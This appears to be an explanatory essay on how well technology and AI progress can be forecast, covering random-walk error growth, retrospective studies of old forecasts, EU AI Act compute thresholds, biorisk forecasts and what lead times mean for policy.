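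A constant doubling time would also be wrong if AI were already speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this and found that Anthropic's score on its capabilities index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026 and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If the relation between index and horizon still holds, a horizon that had been doubling every four months would now double about every two.

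Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Cotra thinks some of the evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but she agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

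Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

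## How forecast error grows with the horizon

METR's trend covers only about seven years, and almost no long-range AI forecasts can be scored yet. Some other technologies have decades of price records, so researchers can make a forecast using only the data up to a past year and check it against the prices that followed.

### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then each year

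y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t + 1)

Here μ is the yearly trend, which is negative when costs fall, and n is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Fitting a line to past prices, the usual form of trend extrapolation, treats such deviations as temporary.

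A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes takes their average, μ̂, as the trend and adds τ years of it to the latest cost. The error after τ years is

τ(μ − μ̂) + n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ

The average of m independent shocks has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying it by τ years multiplies the variance by τ², so the misestimated trend contributes K²τ²/m. The τ future shocks contribute K²τ. They are independent of the past shocks that distorted the estimate, so the two variances add up:

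error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table uses K = 0.2 and m = 10.

| Years ahead | Typical error in y | As a factor | Share of variance from the misestimated trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 20 | 1.55 | 4.7 | 67% |

A cost forecast for next year is typically off by about a fifth, while one for twenty years ahead is off by a factor of nearly five. The error grows roughly with the square root of the horizon at first, then almost in proportion to the horizon once it is much longer than the data record. In this model, random yearly changes and error in the estimated slope contribute equally to the error variance when the horizon is as long as the record. Extending METR's original six-year trend by another six years would therefore mean that half the error variance came from the slope estimate.

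More historical data reduces only the error that comes from estimating the trend. Forty years of data would cut the error in a twenty-year forecast to a factor of three, and even a forecaster who knew the trend exactly would typically miss by a factor of 2.4.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, mostly chemicals, but also transistors, solar panels, Japanese beer and DNA sequencing. They used six years of data at a time to forecast every later year up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter to allow for this and fitted it to the errors. Since the overall size of the errors was fitted, only the match in how they grow across the twenty horizons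 is an independent test. With the fitted value, the one-year error in the table stays at 0.21, but the twenty-year error rises to 2.1, which means a factor of eight.

The formula also assumes that the trend never changes. Some of the 53 technologies' trends did change, and the measured errors include the effect of those changes. The changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, and using up to 16 years of history instead of four kept improving the forecasts, which suggests that the trends were fairly steady. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their full records showed no clear improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop, so someone betting on a promising technology would probably see larger errors than those measured.

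When a trend changes, it adds a forecast error that, on a log scale, grows in proportion to the horizon. For example, if a forecast assumes that training compute will grow fourfold a year and it grows sixfold instead, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 2.25 after two.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. For the fast ones, K was roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. Dividing the forecast error by the yearly trend converts it into years, and the speed of improvement cancels out. With m = 10, a forecast of when a fast-improving technology will reach some level typically misses by about ten months at a one-year horizon and six years at a twenty-year horizon. If this carries over to AI, it could be hard to forecast how large a fast-growing quantity will be on a given date, but no harder than usual to forecast when it will reach a given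 level.

Farmer and Lafond's data on solar panels covered 33 yearly price changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. Extending the trend from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt gives about $0.15 in 2030. They still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correlation between neighbouring shocks, that chance would have been about 1%.

A forecaster can also extrapolate from production instead of time. Wright's law says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds Wright's law only slightly more accurate than a generalised form of Moore's law, which extrapolates from time. The two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction, so agreement between them adds little confidence to a forecast.

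### Published forecasts of inventions

A cost series has a number for every year, but most published technology forecasts concern events, such as the first use of a device, so somebody has to decide whether and when each event happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) made these judgements for about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, part of a project for the US defence department. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by up to three years and still count as successful, while a two-year forecast could be off by about seven months.

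Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at eleven years or more. The decline is more striking because the scoring rule allows an error proportional to the horizon. In the random-walk model, the typical error grows more slowly than that, so under that model long forecasts should have passed more often than short ones. One likely reason they did not is that many of the predicted events never happened, a possibility that a model of steadily falling costs leaves out.

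Only two of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, horizon and method, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods predicted dates most accurately. Experts named more events that eventually happened, but were worse at predicting when. Someone who wants to know whether a technology is feasible might therefore ask an expert, then look for a trend to estimate when it will arrive.

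Carie Mullins, one of the team, extended the work in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. Short-term forecasts were again the most accurate, and forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion. Six of the eight methods were more accurate than a random guess, but the team couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed. A short horizon and a good method therefore make a forecast more likely to be right, but don't guarantee it.

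A later study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), seems to contradict the first two, but it included no short forecasts. It analysed 423 forecasts with horizons of ten years, 11 to 20 years and over 20 years, and found that no time frame was more accurate than another. The sample also included population, energy and natural resources, which often change slowly. Mullins kept the 30% rule, under which success rates can be equal at ten and thirty years even if the errors, measured in years, are three times as large at thirty.

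The rule can also produce odd results, because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. One 1972 forecast was that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, but it counts as right under the 30% rule, which allows a 28-year forecast to miss by more than eight years. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, advises against drawing major conclusions from it and isn't convinced by its comparison with random guesses.

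### Computing did best

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this difference to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing, which had already begun by 1967 and continued.

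Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims on their list, but they were ambiguous about how far they meant it as a forecast. If they expected about that share to come true, they were extremely overconfident, as Open Philanthropy (2017) points out, since only about 45% did. A forecaster who gave each innovation a 92% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.47, far worse than always answering 50%.

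Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much better record. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to rate each from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76, with 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright found a similar difference.

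Kott and Perconti call their 0.76 far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons, but the two numbers measure different things. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any developed country had demonstrated a working system, put one on sale or fielded one experimentally by 2020. A device predicted in 1996 that appeared in 2005 would count as a success, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it only if it appeared between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and removed the forecasters' caveats. But they published in 2018, when some of the technologies still had two years to appear, which would have lowered their score.

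Neither number measures how hard the forecasts were. Predicting that armies will use more drones is easier than predicting a laser gun, and Kott and Perconti had no baseline to adjust for the difference. They also didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. By a third measure, which counts a forecast as right if it pointed to a direction researchers were still actively pursuing, 89% were right. That measure may be enough for someone choosing what research to fund, but a forecast can meet it even if the technology never works.

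| Study | Sample | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts, ten years or more, several fields | Same | No difference between long horizons |
| Albright | 100 innovations, up to 33 years | Panel judges it good and timely | Computing about 80%, other fields below about 50% |
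| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts, 20 to 30 years | Available in some form by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

Kott and Perconti also cite 18 forecasts about mental health care made in 1981, of which 13 were right thirty years later. They describe this 72% accuracy as broadly consistent with their own result. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the 1981 result is weak evidence of skill.

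The better record of computing forecasts is encouraging for forecasts of AI hardware, but it may not extend to AI as a whole. Albright's explanation for that record depends on measurable trends that were already under way, and human-level AI has no agreed measure to extrapolate.

### Political forecasts

Philip Tetlock avoided many of these scoring problems in his study of expert political judgment. He wrote questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over ten years, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. The horizons ran from one to 25 years. Few of the long-horizon questions had resolved when he published the results in 2005, so he compared horizons of one or two years with horizons of mostly three to five.

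Tetlock later wrote that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". People sometimes quote this as if experts did no better than chance at five years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that those for short and longer horizons differed less than he had assumed from the claim.

The 25-year forecasts have since come due. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, cites a 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues in which experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 on them. This low error need not contradict the earlier warning about five years, because forecasts can be more accurate at 25 years than at five if the 25-year questions are easier. The paper covers "slow-motion variables", such as national borders, which seldom change. If only 8% of the events in question happened, someone who answered 8% every time would also score 0.07.

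### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Muehlhauser began his 2019 review by looking for studies that had scored large collections of long-range forecasts. The few he found, including those of Albright, Fye and Kott, had too many limitations to show how accurate such forecasts are. He considered scoring some old forecasting exercises himself, but decided the results wouldn't be worth the effort and commissioned Mullins instead.

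Vague wording was the most obvious obstacle to checking the forecasts. A 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet and its predecessors grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts were precise but still hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

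The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they were 50% confident in each one and a poor result if they were 90% confident. Words like "likely" don't solve this, because readers take them to mean very different numbers. Baselines were usually missing too, so a forecaster who got many answers right might only have had easy questions.

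Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, neither the organisers nor the funders of even the best-known exercises ever checked the results. The exercises seldom had several people or methods answer the same questions, so readers can't tell which forecast best. Even where one method did better, it is hard to say why without a randomised comparison. He was also unsure how much this applied to his own employer, whose staff wrote forecasts quickly while assessing grants.

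Organisers can partly fix a vague question by naming judges in advance and asking forecasters what the judges will decide. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asks whether its panel will agree that AGI exists. The question then has a definite answer, but forecasters have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the technology.

Having no scorable track record is weaker evidence against a forecaster than having a bad one. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be skilled, and right 70% of the time, or guessing, and right 50% of the time. If you score twenty forecasts and ten are right, the probability that the forecaster is skilled falls to about 15%. If all twenty are too vague to score, it stays at 50%. Most long-range forecasting resembles the second case, so Muehlhauser's review gives no grounds for saying that long-range forecasts have failed or for trusting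 them. The random-walk formula and other general arguments still give reason to expect larger errors at longer horizons.

### Learning without feedback

In a decade, someone can predict, check and improve ten times with one-year forecasts but only once with ten-year forecasts. Researchers can shorten the wait by asking people about past events unfamiliar to them, but Sempere considers this an imperfect substitute.

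Sempere also suspects that short-range practice may teach the wrong habits for long-range forecasting. Expecting slow change works well on most questions about the next few months but may be a mistake over decades, and forecasters who don't know where they got the habit won't know when to drop it. The existential risk tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100, which leaves this possibility open.

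Rare events make forecasts even harder to evaluate. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. There is an 82% chance that it doesn't happen within ten years, in which case the second forecaster has the better record despite being wrong about the risk. Even after a catastrophe, the Brier score barely separates them. If one occurs in fifty years, the two forecasters average 0.0196 and 0.0200, where lower is better.

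Another option is to ask forecasters what a different group will forecast a year from now. This gives an answer within a year, but they can score well by predicting the group's opinion without knowing anything about the distant event.

### What forecasting platforms can show

Forecasting platforms have thousands of scored forecasts, but few with long horizons. Most questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, looked one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser describes an unpublished report from the project that measures roughly how often forecasters were on the right side of 50% at different times before a question closed. About 375 days before, ordinary participants did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate then as at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with a slow decline in accuracy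 over longer horizons, but says nobody can know from these data.

One reason for caution is that the early and late forecasts come from different sets of questions. Every question has a forecast from its last week, but only questions open for more than a year can have one made 375 days before they close. If those long-running questions were easier, superforecasters' accuracy could look flat across horizons even if it declined at longer horizons on every question.

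Average scores can hide most of the growth in error if the long-range questions are easier. Suppose forecasters' Brier scores on easy questions are 0.02 one year ahead and 0.06 ten years ahead, and their scores on hard questions are 0.08 and 0.24. Their scores are three times worse at ten years on both kinds of question. But if 80% of the one-year questions are hard and 90% of the ten-year questions are easy, the average scores are 0.068 at one year and 0.078 at ten, a difference of only about 15%.

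Question writers have reason to choose different topics for short and long horizons. A question about a particular AI benchmark makes little sense ten years ahead, because people will probably have stopped using the benchmark, whereas a question about population will still have an answer. The long-range questions that have already resolved are also unrepresentative. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only as "yes", so "yes" outcomes are overrepresented among those that can be scored today.

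Published scores may also combine different horizons. Metaculus averages a forecast's score over the whole time a question is open, so its score of 0.207 for AI questions mixes forecasts made long before the outcome with forecasts made just before it. Prieto looked for an effect of horizon in the site's AI tournament, but the results were inconclusive.

A clean test would have the same people forecast the same quantity, say, one, three and ten years ahead, and repeat this every year, because a single surprise can spoil all the forecasts made on one day. The test would need many unrelated quantities, a baseline for each and a record of who dropped out. Quantities without a ceiling, such as costs or training compute, would be better than percentage scores.

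Farmer and Lafond's test comes closest to measuring how error grows with the horizon, because they applied one rule to the same cost series from every possible starting year. But its twenty-year errors come only from technologies with long records. Steinhardt's contest covered four horizons, but its 2021 forecasts were all made at one time, before the surprising result on the MATH benchmark.

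## What policy and planning can rest on such forecasts

Every measure has a lead time, the time between deciding on it and having it work. Planners can use a forecast to decide when to act only if it is reliable further ahead than the lead time. If a safeguard takes two years to build and nobody can reliably forecast the danger more than a year ahead, a reliable warning will come at least a year too late.

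How much error a planner can accept depends on the decision. Someone hiring staff to test next year's models can manage without knowing whether training compute will grow fourfold or sixfold a year. Over five years, the gap between those two rates compounds to a 7.6-fold difference in compute, which is too much uncertainty for an electricity company planning power stations.

| Decision | Lead time | What forecasts offer over that time |
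|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Months | Good estimates of compute and loss, rougher ones of abilities |
| Passing and enforcing a law | Two to five years or more | Usable ranges for compute, large errors on abilities |
| Building power supply or chip plants | Five years or more | Scenarios that differ by a factor of 30 |

### Testing before release

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and can use smaller models to predict its loss. Both forecasts are available early enough for the developer to schedule a few months of testing. European law already relies on such forecasts. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the law's main criterion for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will.

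Abilities are harder to predict, but evaluators can prepare tests for several levels of ability with little extra work. Building new tests takes longer than running them. Ten months passed between METR's enlarged task suite and its results on much longer tasks. If task horizons double every four months, they grow almost sixfold in that time. An evaluator who waits for a test to saturate before building the next one will therefore spend much of the time without a useful test.

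### Passing a law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), more than five years after the proposal. The forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest were far off even about the next year's MATH score, so nobody could have based the law on a reliable forecast of what models would do in 2026.

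Dates set in law also change. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products (CoinGeek, *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*). The National Law Review reported in July that the change had taken effect. Systems already on the market by the new dates stay exempt unless someone changes them significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by the end of 2030 (Soares 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Lawmakers who set a start date by forecasting when a technology will matter may therefore exempt early products for years.

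### Counting the models above a threshold

For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act relies on training compute, which is easier to forecast than ability. Article 51(2) presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes this as the most concrete of several ways to identify such models. As of July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially crossed the threshold, and outsiders estimated that a few others had too.

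Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will follow. They assumed that total computing power for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This was a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed analysis of chip supply, and 6.3, the growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023. They assigned 30 to 40% of that computing power to training released models and divided that share among large and small models as developers had in the past. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models, with 90% intervals.

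| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The higher threshold comes from an American export framework that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May, less than three weeks after the forecast appeared, that it would rescind the framework.

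A simple approximation shows why the numbers rise the way they do. In past data, models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total, so each factor of ten in size contains roughly the same number of models. If n new models a year fall within each factor of ten, F is the largest training run and C* is the threshold, then

new models above the threshold each year ≈ n · log₁₀(F / C*)

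If F grows 4.1-fold a year, the logarithm rises by 0.61 each year. With n = 15, close to Kumar and Manning's median, each year should bring about nine more new models than the year before. Their median forecasts add 22 models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 over the next three years, so the number added rises by eight to ten a year.

Because F is inside a logarithm, errors in the estimated growth of compute matter less here than in a forecast of compute itself. The number of developers near the frontier matters more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario for 2030 and 528 in its aggressive one. The scenarios differ in investment, in the total number of models and in how many models come near the largest one each year, which ranges from 3 to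 56. That last number depends on how many companies can afford to compete, which is partly an economic question.

The projections for the start of 2027 are close, at 24 and about 30, but both teams used Epoch AI's database, so the agreement adds little confidence.

### Checking the count

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated were above 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost exactly halfway between the 23 that Kumar and Manning's model gave for the end of 2024 and the 45 it gave for the end of 2025. This was a very easy test of their forecast, because about 30 such models already existed when they published it in April. The list had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP for only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven.

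They also ran their model on the years 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed values fell inside the 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for their forecasts. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so this wasn't an independent test.

The actual counts are uncertain too. Epoch AI labelled ten of the 33 estimates speculative, and named 22 other models that were probably below the threshold but might not be. When a developer says too little about training, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It used this method for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and both estimates were only 1.6 times the threshold. As developers publish less about training, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the forecast for 2028 was right.

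The forecast is still useful for some decisions. The regulator can hire for the 51 to 119 models forecast for the end of 2026 and adjust a year later. Fixing a budget now for 2028 would be unwise, because the upper end of that year's range is three times the lower end. Kumar and Manning suggest hiring more staff, narrowing the scope, or lightening the duties for less risky models, and the Commission has the power to change the threshold.

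Regulators could also tie the threshold to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest one. This keeps the workload steadier, though their 90% intervals run from about 6 to 35 models. But if the danger depends on what a model can do, a moving threshold will eventually exempt models as dangerous as those it once covered.

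Algorithmic progress creates the opposite problem for a fixed threshold. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, a developer could have matched it with less than the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP about eight months after its release in March 2023. By August 2026, when enforcement began, 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have been enough, a twentieth of the threshold. Even at 1.4-fold a year, the slow rate Cotra assumed, the requirement would have fallen to 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

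A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models far behind the frontier, while missing smaller ones that are as capable as the models that first crossed it. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. Those decisions require evidence about the model itself, so compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

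### Power supply and chip plants

A large power plant or chip plant can easily take five years or more to plan and build. One that a company approves in late 2026 may not open until after 2031, beyond the period most of the scored AI forecasts cover.

Even for 2030, Epoch AI's scenarios put the cost of the hardware in the largest training cluster at $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion. The median and aggressive scenarios at first implied more electricity use than Epoch AI considered reasonable, so it lowered the investment in both. This makes the forecasts hard for an electricity company to plan with, because their estimates of AI demand already include a guess about how much electricity such companies will supply.

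Long construction times make the next year or two easier to predict, since the largest clusters that will open then are already being built. Beyond that, a planner can buy land, apply for a grid connection and build in stages. These steps cost far less than a finished plant and let the planner decide on size later, when a shorter forecast will be enough.

Sarma and colleagues recommend steady public support for computing infrastructure, research and training regardless of when AGI is expected, because stopping and restarting is expensive. This advice is sensible, but planners can't use it to decide whether to prepare for the $30 billion cluster or the $1 trillion one.

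### A capability that arrived before its forecast date

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on how language models would change the risk of an epidemic. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about experiments that have gone wrong.

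Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that in April 2025, within months of the survey, the researchers and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. A government that had scheduled its safeguards for 2030 on these experts' advice would have been about five years late.

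It would have been late for a test score, though, and forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others also had language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

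| Group | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The virologists expected 40% of the group with language models to succeed, and the superforecasters expected 16%. The observed success rates are consistent with five successes out of 76 without language models and four out of 77 with them. These counts are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but a rise to 27% would have been easy to detect.

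The trial was already under way when the forecasters answered, so their error had little to do with how far ahead they were forecasting. They were predicting what people would achieve in a laboratory, which depends on more than the model's knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices using language models do perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks.

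Models passed the virology test years before experts expected, but the practical benefit it was meant to warn about was smaller than expected. After seeing the trial's result, the median forecaster lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Experts in the first study had said they would put the risk at 1.5% once AI matched the virologists, which it had by then. The two groups contained different people and answered slightly different questions, so their estimates don't directly contradict each other. Still, the gap suggests that people who say in advance what a milestone would mean are also making a forecast, which can be wrong.

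In cybersecurity, one warning can quickly follow another. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in this area on 5 February 2026, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical" (*Path to Astra*). A security team that waited for the first designation before preparing for the second had less than seven months, which is too short for most legislatures to pass and enforce a new law.

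Planning around a central date is risky even if the forecast is well calibrated. Suppose a safeguard takes five years to build. If AGI arrives this century, the expert panel's forecast gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Builders who start in 2045, to finish in the median year, have a 50% chance of being late. To reduce that to 25%, they would have to start by 2034. The early part of the distribution matters most to them, but forecasters have the least evidence about it because early arrivals are unusual.

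### Acting on measurements

An if-then commitment does not require predicting when an ability will arrive. A developer or government decides in advance that if a model shows a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place before release or further training. AI companies' safety frameworks, including OpenAI's, work roughly this way.

Such a commitment still needs a short forecast, because the safeguards have a lead time as well. If an ability doubles every d months and the safeguard takes L months to prepare, the trigger has to be no higher than

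trigger = dangerous level · 2^(−L/d)

If an ability doubles every four months and preparation takes twelve months, preparation must start when the ability is at an eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every seven months, preparation can wait until it is at about 30% of that level. Evaluators who test only every four months need an extra margin, which lowers the starting point in the faster case to a sixteenth. The forecast covers only a year, but planners must also know which level is dangerous, which the laboratory trial showed is hard to judge from test scores.

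Someone also has to measure the ability and decide whether it has reached the threshold. OpenAI makes both of its cyber designations itself, and it can drop a category, as it did with persuasion. A rule a company can rewrite protects less than one an outsider enforces, though the outsider needs access to the model before release.

Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessing plans when certain triggers occur, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would count against long timelines. They also warn against tying a fixed response to such triggers. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated hard benchmarks, and policy didn't change dramatically after any single milestone. The significance of a threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people dispute it once the threshold is reached.

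This weakens the case for if-then commitments mainly where the right response is unclear. A trigger has to be precise if it obliges a company to delay a release, but it can be vague if it obliges officials to meet and review a plan. Both triggers in the RAND report are also hard to check today. METR considers its main suite unreliable above 16 hours, far short of several weeks, and the best figures on automated AI research come from the companies themselves.

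RAND's list of indicators also went out of date quickly. It describes leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that annual assessments may be too slow and want several continuously updated indicators.

They would also use different evidence for different policies. Security measures should begin when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, before the model is on sale. Governments can wait for observed changes in jobs and wages before using retraining programmes and benefit systems to help workers, but they have to build those systems beforehand, which takes years.

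### Measures for many futures

Some measures are worth taking under almost any forecast. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. They also recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, just as military planners prepare for wars they consider unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treats a slowdown, steady progress, and a sharp acceleration before 2030 as plausible. The OECD has set out four scenarios for the same period, from stalled to accelerating progress.

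Conditional forecasts can help planners decide which measure to fund first, which a list of scenarios doesn't show. In the biological-risk study, for example, experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% in the same scenario if models had safeguards against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By their estimates, these measures would remove about 90% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. Screening would also stop someone who had learned the methods from a textbook, so it would be useful even if AI progress stalled.

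Sempere complains that most AI forecasting questions have no such link to a decision. For example, no one could decide what to do just by knowing software's share of American GDP in 2030.

### Should short timelines justify costly action now?

Some people argue that governments should act as if AI will arrive soon, because being unprepared is much worse than preparing too early. In its simplest form, the argument says to act now if

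p · H > C

Acting early is worthwhile if the chance that waiting would make a measure too late, multiplied by the harm the measure would prevent, is at least the cost of acting early. If the harm is a hundred times the cost, a 1% chance is enough. Redwood Research read Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 as implying a chance of about 50%, while its own estimate was 6%. If the chance of being too late is about as large as those probabilities, a measure costing 1% of the harm is worth taking early on either view, and one costing 20% is worth taking early only on Anthropic's.

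The argument is sound for cheap measures that governments can reverse. For expensive ones, Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument can justify almost any precaution, because someone can always name a large enough catastrophe. They also list drawbacks that are easy to overlook, such as rules that favour large companies, obstacles to defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody does. Unless C includes these drawbacks, the comparison will be biased towards acting. Forecasters also have no track record of estimating p for human-level AI, so a costly policy should not depend on whether p is 6% or 50%.

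Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reach a very different conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, like earlier general technologies, and consider forecasts of its risks too weak to guide drastic policy. They argue that governments should instead build resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever form it takes. The laboratory trial partly supports their view, because obstacles outside the model mattered more than forecasters expected.

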